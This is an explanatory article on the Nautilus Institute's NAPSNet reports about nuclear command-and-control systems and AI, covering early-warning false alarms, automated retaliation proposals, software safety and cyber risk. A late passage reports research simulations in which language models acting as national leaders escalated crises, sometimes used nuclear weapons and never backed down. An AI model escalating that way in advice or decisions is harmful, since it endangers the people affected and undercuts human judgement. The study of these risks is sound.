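# The Nautilus Institute's NAPSNet Special Reports on nuclear command and artificial intelligence

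## What are the NAPSNet Special Reports, and how did the nuclear command project begin?

The NAPSNet Special Reports are a series of online policy papers from the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a research organisation with a long interest in the Asia-Pacific. In 2019 and 2020 the series carried the papers of a project on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack and direct or restrain their nuclear forces. Artificial intelligence comes into the project as one of several new technologies, along with cyber operations and quantum communications, that militaries might build into NC3 systems or use against them, but it is not the main subject of most of the papers.

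The Nautilus Institute launched the Nautilus Peace and Security Network, or NAPSNet, in November 1993. One of its early products was a daily news summary, which ended in December 2010, partly because of instant news services and falling donor support, according to the institute's *Daily Report Archives*. In *The Nautilus Peace and Security Network (NAPSNet)*, the institute describes the Special Reports as longer and often more technical than its weekly digest and opinion pieces. They cover a wide range of subjects; in the same weeks of 2019 as the NC3 papers, the institute posted estimates of North Korea's petroleum supply and a method for working out how much uranium the country had produced.

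Many contributors come from outside the institute. Those for the NC3 project included a British rear admiral, an American colonel, several political scientists and a specialist in software safety. In a notice attached to every paper, Nautilus states that the views do not necessarily reflect the institute's position and that it seeks a diversity of opinion in order to find common ground. It also invites replies, but will consider circulating them only if the writer gives a name, an affiliation and consent. Some papers had a second outlet, such as Harvey's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), which was also due to appear in the journal *Comparative Strategy*.

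### How NC3 works

Peter Hayes, the co-founder and director of Nautilus, points out in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (2021) that nuclear-armed states do not share a definition of NC3, and some may not use the term at all. But their systems all do much the same job, which is to carry information from sensors to a leader and orders from the leader to the weapons.

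In the American system, satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a missile launch. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then detect the missile itself, which gives a second reading from a different kind of sensor. Staff at assessment centres in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington judge whether the signals mean an attack or something harmless. If they think it is an attack, they alert the national command, and advisers brief the president, who decides how to respond. Any order then goes out by cable, radio and satellite to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

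The Nautilus Institute's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) gives rough timings for an attack on the United States or its allies. The first warheads could land within 10 to 15 minutes if the missiles came from close by, and within about 30 if they came from another continent. Detecting the launch, checking it, briefing the president and reaching a decision would take at least 13 minutes and more probably 15. Ordering and launching a reply would take at least four to eight more. The total is about 17 to 23 minutes, which leaves very little slack in a long-range attack for a president who wants to launch on warning (to fire back before the incoming warheads land). Warheads launched from close by may land before the president has decided.

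An NC3 system also has to meet two conflicting demands. Positive control is the assurance that weapons will work when a legitimate leader orders their use. Negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them otherwise, whether by accident, by mistake or without authority. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) describes elements of both in South Africa's former arsenal. For negative control, no single government body could assemble a complete weapon, and the codes for removing its parts from storage passed from the president down through two ministers and their subordinates. For positive control, the president had to send an affirmative instruction to the air base holding the weapon. Pakistan faces a harder version of the problem. Keeping authority at the centre guards against misuse, but a field unit that lost contact with the centre during an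 Indian attack could not fire unless it already had permission.

Warning systems can also fail in two ways. A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real one. Reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a centre that requires confirmation from several sensors will reject more glitches but take longer to recognise a real attack. False positives are routine. The Nautilus Institute counts 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

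How much a leader should believe an alarm depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system catches 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, because there are so many more quiet days on which a false alarm can occur. If the government puts the chance of attack at one in a hundred during a crisis, the same alarm is real about nine times in ten. Only the government's prior belief has changed, not the sensors, and if fear or bad intelligence has inflated that belief, the nine-in-ten figure is too high.

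### From an essay to three workshops

Hayes had been writing about these problems for some years before the project. In *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, which Nautilus posted on 17 February 2015, Hayes complained that very few leaders or strategists were paying attention to how complicated the setting of nuclear command had become. The essay's central idea was that the separate command systems of nuclear-armed states behave in some ways as one "meta-system", because the states watch one another's forces and react to what they see. Hayes argued that during the Cold War this coupling could have produced a catastrophe even if every component on both sides had worked as designed. Hayes thanked the strategist Paul Bracken and the engineer Nancy Leveson, among others, for comments on drafts, and both later wrote papers for the project.

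A series of false news reports and false alarms in Seoul, Guam, Hawaii and Japan in 2017 and early 2018 raised a more immediate worry. In *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, Hayes (2018) asked whether a surge of such material could set off a state's early warning system.

In 2017 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, had awarded Nautilus $600,000 over two years to assemble an expert group and draft an international code of conduct for NC3. It also supported the work on social media and paid for all three of the project's workshops.

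The first workshop, in October 2018, examined how social media posts might cause a false alarm at an early warning centre or cloud a commander's judgement. Nautilus convened it with the Preventive Defense Project at Stanford University and Technology for Global Security (Tech4GS), now called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The full report dates the meeting to 10 October. The Nautilus web page gives the date as 20 October, which was a Saturday and is probably a mistake.

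The same three organisations convened the largest meeting, on NC3 worldwide, at Stanford's Hoover Institution on 22 and 23 January 2019. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a third meeting followed at Stanford on 21 and 22 October 2019, this time with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security as a partner and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation as co-host. It addressed the narrower, more practical question of how leaders could still talk to each other if their NC3 systems failed under stress.

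All three meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Serving and retired officers can therefore speak more freely, and Hayes told the January meeting that outside scholars depended on their willingness to do so.

### The January 2019 workshop and its synthesis report

Hayes and colleagues describe the January meeting as a workshop of fifty NC3 experts. The event notice they print at the back mentions about 30 experts plus observers from relevant agencies, so the fifty may include the observers. The first day focused mostly on national systems, and the second on American NC3 and lessons from other complex technical enterprises.

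In an opening address, Hayes explained why the project looked at the whole world when nearly all the existing research was about the United States. Up-to-date descriptions of most national systems did not exist, and nobody knew much about how these systems affect strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Thirty-five states, counting American allies, also depend directly on nuclear deterrence and so on somebody's NC3. Better NC3 might make a deterrent threat more credible and war less likely, but a state could also use it to back up coercive threats, which Hayes thought more dangerous. He conceded that even insiders find it hard to separate the effect of NC3 from that of everything else in a state's nuclear posture.

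The last reason was that all NC3 systems face common problems and might share some solutions. Hayes suggested a common vocabulary, a reading room of key documents, better hotlines and the code of conduct that MacArthur had funded. This is the most hopeful of the three reasons, but it has the weakest record. Participants recalled that American attempts to share permissive action links, the coded locks that stop an unauthorised person from arming a weapon, had not succeeded with the Soviet Union or Russia. Pakistan had turned down an offer of exchange because the exchange might reveal its weapon designs.

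Hayes and colleagues write of fourteen NC3 systems in some places and fifteen in others. The fourteen belong to the nine nuclear-armed states and five NATO members with a role in delivering American bombs: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The fifteenth is South Africa's, which no longer exists but which historians can still study. In the 2021 essay, however, Hayes gives fifteen as the number of states with such systems today. Bracken, who also included missile defence and key intelligence sites, counted no fewer than eighteen countries.

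The synthesis report, published in May 2019, called for urgent work on ageing NC3, above all in the United States, and for dialogue between the states that operate these systems. Hayes and colleagues warned that growing complexity could cause accidents, and that new technologies, including AI, might make NC3 more stable in some respects but create new ways for it to fail. They also wanted policymakers to reconsider arrangements in which one person can order a nuclear strike with little or no consultation. The summary is firmer on this last point than the body of the report, which includes an objection that adding people to the chain slows decisions in a crisis and may make them less rational, and concludes that no way of organising command authority is clearly preferable.

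That mismatch is a good reason to be careful with the document as evidence. It is a rapporteur's summary, for which the rapporteur and the conveners take sole responsibility. It is useful for learning what people with experience of these systems were worried about in early 2019, and where they disagreed. But readers can't tell from it how many participants held a given view, or whether a remark came from someone who had run the system or someone who had read about it. One participant's opinion that the American president's connection to the nuclear forces is "excellent" might reflect expertise or institutional loyalty, and readers can't check which. They can check the claims that cite a public document, such as those about software faults in one communications terminal. The summary also contains small errors, such as dating the attempted coup in Turkey to 2015 instead of July 2016.

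### The papers

The individual papers are easier to assess because they have named authors. Hayes and colleagues listed 29 as forthcoming. Ten are country profiles, one for each nuclear-armed state and one for Turkey. The other four NATO host countries have none, so Hayes's first gap was only partly filled. The profiles also vary in how much their writers could find out. Myeongguk Cheon's profile of North Korea ends with many questions still open, and Benoît Pelopidas stresses in his profile of France that the available accounts are partial and conflicting.

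Five papers deal with technology and the ways an enemy might attack or disrupt NC3:

- Elsa Kania on new technologies in China's system
- Jon Lindsay on cyber operations
- Carol Ann Jones on attacks against NC3
- James Acton on systems that serve nuclear and conventional forces at once
- Daryl Press on how vulnerable NC3 can make a crisis more dangerous

Another six papers covered engineering, industry and American modernisation. Leveson wrote on avoiding inadvertent war, Eric Grosse on computer security, Mason Willrich on the electricity grid as a parallel, Elvert Gardner on the industrial base, and John Harvey and Curtis McGiffin on the next American system. William Boothby covered the law of armed conflict. The papers on decision-making were by Alex Wellerstein on individual versus group control, Vipin Narang on when states hand over the ability to use weapons, Paul Davis on what a command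 system should be for, and Sam Savage on false positives. Ron Schouten wrote on insider threats, and Gary Ackerman on non-state groups that might acquire a weapon. Bracken supplied the global framework.

The Institute for Security and Technology archive has 27 of the 29 papers, dated from May 2019 (Bracken's) to November 2019 (Acton's). McGiffin's and Savage's are missing. Nautilus's listings for those months omit them too, but this is weak evidence that they were never published, because the listings also omit Kania's paper, which is on the Nautilus site. If Savage's paper was never published, the project lost its only paper specifically on the statistics of false alarms. A few titles changed before publication. Leonid Ryabikhin's paper on ballistic missile early warning became *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, and Kania's "Potential Technological Augmentation of PLA NC3 Architectures"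 became *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019). (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.) Three more papers followed in May and June 2020, after the last workshop: Bracken on attacks against communications, Ron Minnich on open-source hardware, and Tom Berson on lessons from an encryption competition.

The Institute for Security and Technology gives an AI subject tag to only three of the 27 papers: Kania's, Leveson's and Press's. Tags are a rough guide to a paper's contents, but the published summaries also suggest that few of the papers focus on AI. Only Kania's summary names artificial intelligence as a subject. Leveson's paper is about software and complexity in general, and Press's is about threats to NC3 and the risks states may take to protect their arsenals.

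## What did the reports expect AI to do to early warning and launch decisions?

The project's two most detailed papers on machines in nuclear early warning are by Kania, who wrote about what China might build, and Ryabikhin (2019), who described what Russia already had in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Both were more concerned with the steps before a launch decision, in which a sensor reading becomes a warning and somebody has a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. Neither predicted that a computer would take over the decision to launch.

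### China and the fear of missing an attack

China had long relied on land-based missiles, run by what is now the Rocket Force. By 2019 it also had missile submarines and was planning a new bomber, which would give it a triad of nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Only the Rocket Force had much experience with NC3, so the navy and air force would have to build much of theirs from scratch. Kania thought this might make China more willing to try new technologies than the United States, which had to work around decades-old equipment.

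Chinese strategists also worried more about false negatives than false positives. With a small arsenal, weak early warning and an opponent with better weapons, they feared a surprise attack that nobody detected. The Chinese military had less experience of false alarms than the American and Russian militaries and seemed less concerned about them. Its official texts called for "rapid reaction". A 2015 textbook from China's National Defense University treats a quick response as a precondition for striking back and says missile units should always be on high alert. Kania read this as a possible move towards launch on warning, but could not confirm it.

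Such a move would make errors in the warning system much more dangerous, because a country that launches on warning may fire before it learns that an alarm is false. A country can tolerate a false alarm if it stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China appeared to do at the time, and waits out an attack before retaliating.

Kania saw several possible uses for AI. Fusion software could combine readings from many sensors into one picture, and a state electronics company had advertised early warning equipment with this ability at the 2018 Zhuhai air show. Image-recognition software could search satellite pictures faster than analysts can, and researchers linked to the Rocket Force's engineering university were publishing on the subject. Chinese companies had reportedly launched satellites with AI chips on board. Decision-support software could suggest courses of action to commanders,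 and the navy reportedly planned to put such a system on its nuclear submarines to reduce their captains' mental workload. AI could also help missiles, including those that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, to recognise and track targets.

This is decent evidence of interest, but papers by military engineers show only what they are studying, and a display at an air show shows only what a company hopes to sell. Kania found no "unambiguous evidence" that China had put AI into its NC3 or would do so soon. In the synthesis report, Hayes and colleagues wrote that automatic dispatch of orders might soon enter China's system, but they cited no source, so Kania's more cautious assessment is the better guide. Kania also wrote that cloud computing and 5G might move data faster but could give attackers new openings, and that quantum links were too fragile to rely on for NC3.

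Kania took no position on whether AI would make false alarms more or less common. AI could calm a crisis by giving a clearer picture of what an opponent was doing. But an enemy could corrupt the data or attack the hardware, and there is very little data for training such a system.

Participants at the January 2019 workshop had similar doubts. Hayes and colleagues describe machine learning as mostly untested "in the wild" and unpredictable outside test conditions, and they report repeated warnings about exaggerating AI's value. Exaggeration can do harm even where the technology does not work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks countries will take in adding AI to nuclear systems. A government that overrates its rival's AI might hurry to install its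 own.

### Russia's automatic warnings

Russia had already automated much of its warning system, using algorithms that engineers built from models of how an enemy might attack. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, says one of the system's founding principles was to automate messages as much as possible. The designers of Oko, its satellite component, first planned a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that an operator could also judge the missile situation. They later dropped it, arguing that highly qualified specialists develop the decision algorithm and keep verifying and improving it, while an operator has much less training and may be in a poor emotional state.

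The software now automatically raises the threat level in a warning. The operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake and should go no further. Ryabikhin adds that operators rarely need to make a decision, but that the process would be impossible without them.

The designers had a point about frightened and poorly trained officers, but developers can test an algorithm only for the situations they think of. Ryabikhin concedes that nobody can foresee every natural event, emergency or provocation and write it into the code, and mentions that the software had trouble handling the behaviour of the sun for some time. Sunlight also caused the best-known false alarm in Oko's history. In September 1983 the system reported several American missile launches after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,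 judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The operator's separate channel preserves some of the protection that human judgment provided then, but how much depends on whether a superior with only minutes left will listen to an officer who disagrees with the software.

### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

Russia also has a system called Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" by Western writers, which is meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command. Ryabikhin cites the Russian defence ministry for its introduction in 1986, and a 2011 newspaper interview in which the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed that it was still on duty. Beyond that, Ryabikhin openly relays rumours. According to one, from a Russian website, AI software forms the core of the system and monitors events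 through its own sensors. If Russia decides to retaliate, special missiles take off and broadcast the launch order to any surviving forces.

Kania gives a different account, in which the Soviet Union explored a fully automatic counterstrike system, the Dead Hand, but deployed Perimeter, which used some kind of AI mainly for communications and kept a human in the loop.

The best evidence on this point is in a reader's comment under Ryabikhin's paper. The reader quotes a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had served on the Soviet General Staff. Yarynich wrote that a crew in a hardened command centre could send the launch order only if the leadership had given preliminary authorisation, the crew had lost all contact with the leadership, and several types of sensor had detected nuclear explosions. The system could not prepare the order without the crew. This supports Kania's account,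 at least for the Soviet period, but the book is more than twenty years old and can't show how Perimeter works today.

### How much is an alarm worth?

Kania left open how AI would affect the two kinds of warning error. The workshop had a tool for thinking about this, a "False Positives Calculator." Hayes and colleagues mention a demonstration of it and a discussion of people's tendency to underestimate how likely false positives are. Sam Savage, who wrote *The Flaw of Averages*, was due to contribute the project's missing paper on false positives. *The War on Terror and National Defense*, a page on his website, offers a free spreadsheet with the same name as the calculator, which he and Howard Wainer had introduced in *Chance* magazine.

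The earlier example, in which the same alarm was far more believable in a crisis than on a quiet day, relied on Bayes' rule. Call the chance of an attack before the alarm *p*, the share of real attacks that the system detects *d*, and the share of occasions without an attack on which it raises a false alarm *f*. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = (*d* × *p*) ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a hypothetical warning system detects 99% of attacks (*d*) and has a 1% false alarm rate (*f*). If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before the alarm, the alarm is real about 1% of the time. In a bad crisis, where that chance was already 1 in 20, the alarm is real about 84% of the time. If AI raises the detection rate to 99.9% but also raises the false alarm rate to 2%, the crisis figure falls to about 72%.

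In 20,000 crises of this kind, there would be 1,000 attacks. The old system would miss ten of them and raise 190 false alarms, while the new one would miss one and raise 380 false alarms. A government that fears a missed attack above all else, as Kania thought China's did, might accept 190 more false alarms to detect nine more attacks. But if that government also launches on warning, each extra false alarm could start a nuclear war by mistake.

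AI could also make alarms more trustworthy. If it left detection at 99% and cut false alarms to 0.1%, an alarm in the same crisis would be real about 98% of the time. Detection in this example is already almost perfect, so nearly all of the possible improvement comes from reducing false alarms.

It is hard to know which of these systems you have. Engineers can use missile tests and simulations, and they can count false alarms on ordinary days. But they have few real crises to learn from and no nuclear missile attacks, so they can't check a claimed detection rate of 99.9% under real conditions. Kania's remark about scarce data is important here because it applies to testing as much as to training.

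### The 2019 argument over automated retaliation

The boldest proposal for AI in NC3 came from a workshop contributor, Curtis McGiffin, but it appeared outside the series. In August 2019, he and Adam Lowther published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* (Lowther and McGiffin 2019). They argued that American leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. One RAND engineer estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. A stealthy cruise missile might get close without being noticed.

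They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system would select the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is a fair description of the system, though they were more hesitant about it than their title suggests. AI was the last of their four options, after forces that could better absorb a first strike, a policy of pre-emption, and weapons placed close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They wrote that choosing among the four was not their main concern. They also called AI's failures "numerous" and admitted that nuclear war, unlike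 the board game Go, offers no repeated games to learn from. Kania raised the same data problem, but Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged it while arguing for automation. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

Much of the case rests on the assumption that the United States must respond before the warheads land. If enough submarines would survive to retaliate the next day, a president doesn't have to decide within six minutes. Some of the workshop discussion supported this view, and Hayes and colleagues report that a thorough rethink of NC3's purpose would almost certainly give launching under attack a lower priority, except during a sustained crisis. A surprise attack could still kill the leadership or cut its communications before anyone gave an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with this serious problem and, if Yarynich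 was right, did so without removing the crew.

Philip Reiner, who ran Tech4GS, and Alexa Wehsener, an analyst there, answered in the same magazine that November with *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019). They pointed out that NC3 already used some AI and asked where more of it would be worth the risk. They identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39% could plausibly use deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks. Most of their examples were mundane, such as signal processing and submarine radio rooms. They also wrote that more than 93 systems across all of American NC3 could use deep learning, but this figure appears to be 39% of 240, the highest estimate of the total. None of the designers they spoke to had mentioned intending to use deep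 learning in these systems.

Reiner and Wehsener wanted people to keep making launch decisions. They also warned that errors may accumulate as each system passes information to the next. For example, if ten components in a chain are each right 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. A president could therefore have complete control over the decision and still base it on false information.

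### How the forecasts look in 2026

Kania's forecast of what the Chinese military would want has held up well. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for data fusion, satellite image analysis, decision support and targeting, the main uses Kania had identified. The military also values decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers, much as Oko's designers preferred their algorithm to the system's operators.

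But the requests don't show that China has put AI into its NC3. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and could not tell which projects had produced anything usable. Many of the contracts were small and due within three to six months, which suggests experiments. The requests also don't separate out nuclear uses. The public evidence on whether China's NC3 uses AI is not much better than it was in 2019.

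Some of the requests are for software that would use news and social media to predict unrest or political tension. If leaders trusted such forecasts, AI would influence both the reading of the sensors and *p*, the leaders' belief before any alarm sounded about the chance of an attack. A mistaken forecast could then make a false alarm look credible.

Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's push for faster reactions and combined sensor data undermines "dual phenomenology", the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. The rule is powerful when the sensors fail independently. With the 99% and 1% rates used above, two such sensors would both give a false alarm only once in 10,000 quiet occasions, and in the crisis example an alarm confirmed by both would be real 99.8% of the time. If a single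 model interprets both feeds, one mistake could produce both confirmations, and much of the benefit would disappear.

Developments in the United States have been closer to what Reiner and Wehsener wanted than to a Dead Hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner 2025) describes the AI going into NC3 as narrow, meaning each system does a specific job. Missile warning relies on rule-based software that sends its findings to human operators to check. A newer tool, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Reiner co-wrote both pieces, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

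However, Mishra and Reiner also quote a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The command promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise seems to cover warning as well as launch. Strategic Command also wants AI to speed up human decisions, but a human check does little good if the person has no time to make it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise makes meaningful human control one of its five principles, and treats some risks as inherent in machine learning.

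The best-known political commitment is narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses this as an easy promise because, it argues, neither leader would ever have considered doing otherwise. That may be true of the two presidents, but Lowther and McGiffin had discussed the alternative in print. More importantly, the promise covers only the last step. It would still allow a system that raised the threat level automatically, as Russia's does, or software that recommended a response.

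That last kind of software has changed the most since the papers appeared. Kania expected AI to improve military war games, but none of the 2019 papers foresaw general-purpose language models that could play the part of a national leader. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models controlled eight invented countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between newer models. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure.

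These were games with no real consequences, and different instructions might have produced different behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often a model advising a real government would recommend escalation. But they raise the possibility, which the false-alarm calculation leaves out, that the advice could be dangerous even if the sensors were right.

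## Why did the engineering and cyber papers warn against more software?

Most of the dangers described so far involve a machine that gets something wrong. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019), an MIT engineer who had worked on the safety of complex systems for nearly 40 years, was more worried about systems that cause a disaster even when every part works as intended. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, wrote the project's paper on cyber operations. His main worry was that a state with secret access to an opponent's NC3 might become too confident to back down in a crisis.

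### Conservative engineering

Leveson argued that NC3 systems had avoided catastrophe, despite false alarms, mostly because their engineers were very conservative. Her best example is the bomb itself, whose designers prevented accidental detonation through "isolation, incompatibility, and inoperability". Roughly, barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators, an accident is very unlikely to imitate the arming signal, and vital parts stop working in a fire or crash before the barriers fail. The designers relied on simple mechanical devices and kept software out. American nuclear weapons have been in serious accidents, including at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, but none caused a nuclear explosion.

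The argument fits bombs better than early warning, which has used computers since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two false warnings of a Soviet attack, one from a training tape in 1979 and one from a faulty computer chip in 1980. American forces went on higher alert both times. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Nautilus Institute's Peter Hayes.) Conservative engineering alone did not prevent a launch, because people also had to check and reject the warnings. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) leaves open whether the long record of false alarms without a launch reflects well-run organisations or good luck.

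### Accidents in which nothing fails

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed while trying to land. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which engineers expected and considered normal. The programmers had learned that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines and the lander fell. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

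Leveson also tells of Navy aircraft ferrying missiles. One pilot was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. She gives no source for this story, so the lander example is better evidence.

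A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety means freedom from losses, and it is a property of the whole system. Reiner and Wehsener's warning that errors accumulate along a chain was about reliability. Perfectly reliable components would eliminate that problem, but they would not have prevented the Mars lander's crash. A spare computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines.

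Leveson blamed methods of analysis that were 50 to 75 years old. Engineers divide a system into parts, estimate how often each will fail and combine the results. This works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects. It also assumes that failures are random, as when a worn bearing breaks at an unpredictable moment. But a design error in software will produce the same fault whenever the same conditions arise, so an average failure rate means little.

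### What Leveson recommended

Leveson's alternative, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person or a program, relies on a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The lander's software wrongly registered that the craft was already on the ground, and an early warning system might register an attack that isn't happening. The result can be the same whether a design error or an enemy corrupted the model, so she wanted engineers to treat safety and cyber security as one problem. She assumed that enemies would get in and wanted systems that would prevent them from doing serious harm.

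STPA, a method based on STAMP, starts with an outcome to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it. In 2005 the American Missile Defense Agency used it to look for ways its new defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson illustrates the results with a fictional system. Its computer enables the launcher if an operator gives permission to fire and the system has at least one active track, meaning a target it is still following. Operators can choose among several rules for when an old track stops being active. If they switch them all off, old tracks stay active indefinitely, and one mistaken permission to fire enables the launcher when there is nothing to shoot at. In another scenario, the commands to enable and disable the launcher travel over different channels, so a delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" meant to cancel it.

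These were defensive interceptors, not nuclear missiles. Leveson also helped develop the method, and she reports that evaluations found it more effective than older ones but gives no figures. The first scenario does support her main point, though, because testing each part separately would find nothing wrong.

Better analysis achieves little if managers ignore it. Leveson notes that investigators of the *Columbia* shuttle loss, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident found organisational causes at least as important as technical ones. Her example of good practice is the Space Shuttle's flight software, which had very few errors in flight, though it was never bug-free. NASA kept direct control of the work, settled the requirements before anyone wrote code, and tested and reviewed the software thoroughly. It also helped that the computers had too little memory for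 people to keep adding features. Complex software can therefore be very good if an organisation is willing to pay for it. But good software doesn't make a whole system safe, and NASA still lost two shuttles.

For NC3, Leveson recommended removing unnecessary complexity, using hardware where engineers could more easily assure it, and developing better ways to analyse technology and organisations together. She accepted that keeping software out of critical functions would no longer be possible. But she wanted to prohibit AI because engineers had no way, then or in the foreseeable future, to show that it deserved enough trust. She thought that in almost all cases people wanted AI because it was "sexy" and fun, not because they needed it. Her discussion of AI is only a few sentences long and includes no example of an AI system failing.

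### A terminal that lost its messages

The workshop's own example of excessive complexity was FAB-T, the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals, a set of satellite terminals that had to serve commanders in both nuclear and conventional operations. Hayes and colleagues, citing Pentagon reports, write that developers produced 1.3 million lines of code between 2002 and 2010, and that there were more than a hundred anomaly reports. A later evaluation found that software problems had prevented terminals from receiving emergency action messages, which carry orders to nuclear forces. Some messages that did arrive were corrupted.

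The lost messages are much stronger evidence than the hundred reports, which amount to only about one for every 13,000 lines, because delivering messages was one of the terminal's most important jobs. Hayes and colleagues present FAB-T as a warning against giving every user every function on the same equipment. They also quote the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said that designers can make software "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

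FAB-T's problems support the general case against complexity, but not Leveson's more unusual claim about accidents without failures, because losing messages is an ordinary reliability failure. They are also not direct evidence about machine learning. Programmers wrote FAB-T's code and could in principle trace a missing message to the faulty lines and repair them. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, so there may be no faulty line to find. The programme continued despite the problems, and in 2026 Hays listed FAB-T among the equipment linking command aircraft to protected satellites.

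### Why secrecy makes a weakness more dangerous

A state with access to an opponent's NC3 can gather intelligence in peacetime and might be able to stop the opponent from using its weapons in a war, but Lindsay thought very few states could get that access. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of a secret and specialised system, and has to predict how its staff would cope when parts of it stopped working. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, even though Iran had no working arsenal to protect. An attacker would also want other forces ready in case the operation failed. Lindsay therefore expected attempts to come mainly from other nuclear powers. He thought the most dangerous pairing was a strong cyber power against a small arsenal with weak defences, such as the United States against North Korea.

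Nuclear weapons deter because opponents know about them, and a state can display its missiles without making them useless. But if a state reveals that it can disable an enemy's command system, the enemy will fix the weakness. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem". The attacker can't use its advantage as a threat, and the target doesn't know that its deterrent has weakened.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, on an invented scale. The attacker could seize it all, but would lose 1,000 if the target retaliated with nuclear weapons. If retaliation is almost certain, the attacker should accept a compromise. Now suppose the attacker has secretly gained access to the target's NC3 and believes the chance of retaliation has fallen to 1%. An attack now seems to be worth 90 (100 minus 1% of 1,000), so the attacker refuses any settlement worth less. The target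 still trusts its deterrent, so it assumes the attacker is bluffing and offers 50. Both are reasoning sensibly from what they know. The attacker could reveal its access to show that it isn't bluffing, but the target would then repair its system and the advantage would disappear.

In the same example, the attack makes sense only if the attacker is right about the chance of retaliation. If the true chance is 10%, the attack is worth nothing, and at 20% it is a disaster. The attacker can't safely find out which figure is right, because a realistic test might alert the target. Lindsay lists this sort of overconfidence as a separate danger. The harm from nuclear war would also be far more than ten times the value of most disputed territory, so a sensible attacker would need to be much surer than in this example, which is a good reason to think such attacks would be rare. Lindsay describes all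 21 of his routes to escalation as very unlikely, but considers this one the most dangerous because even clear-headed leaders could follow it.

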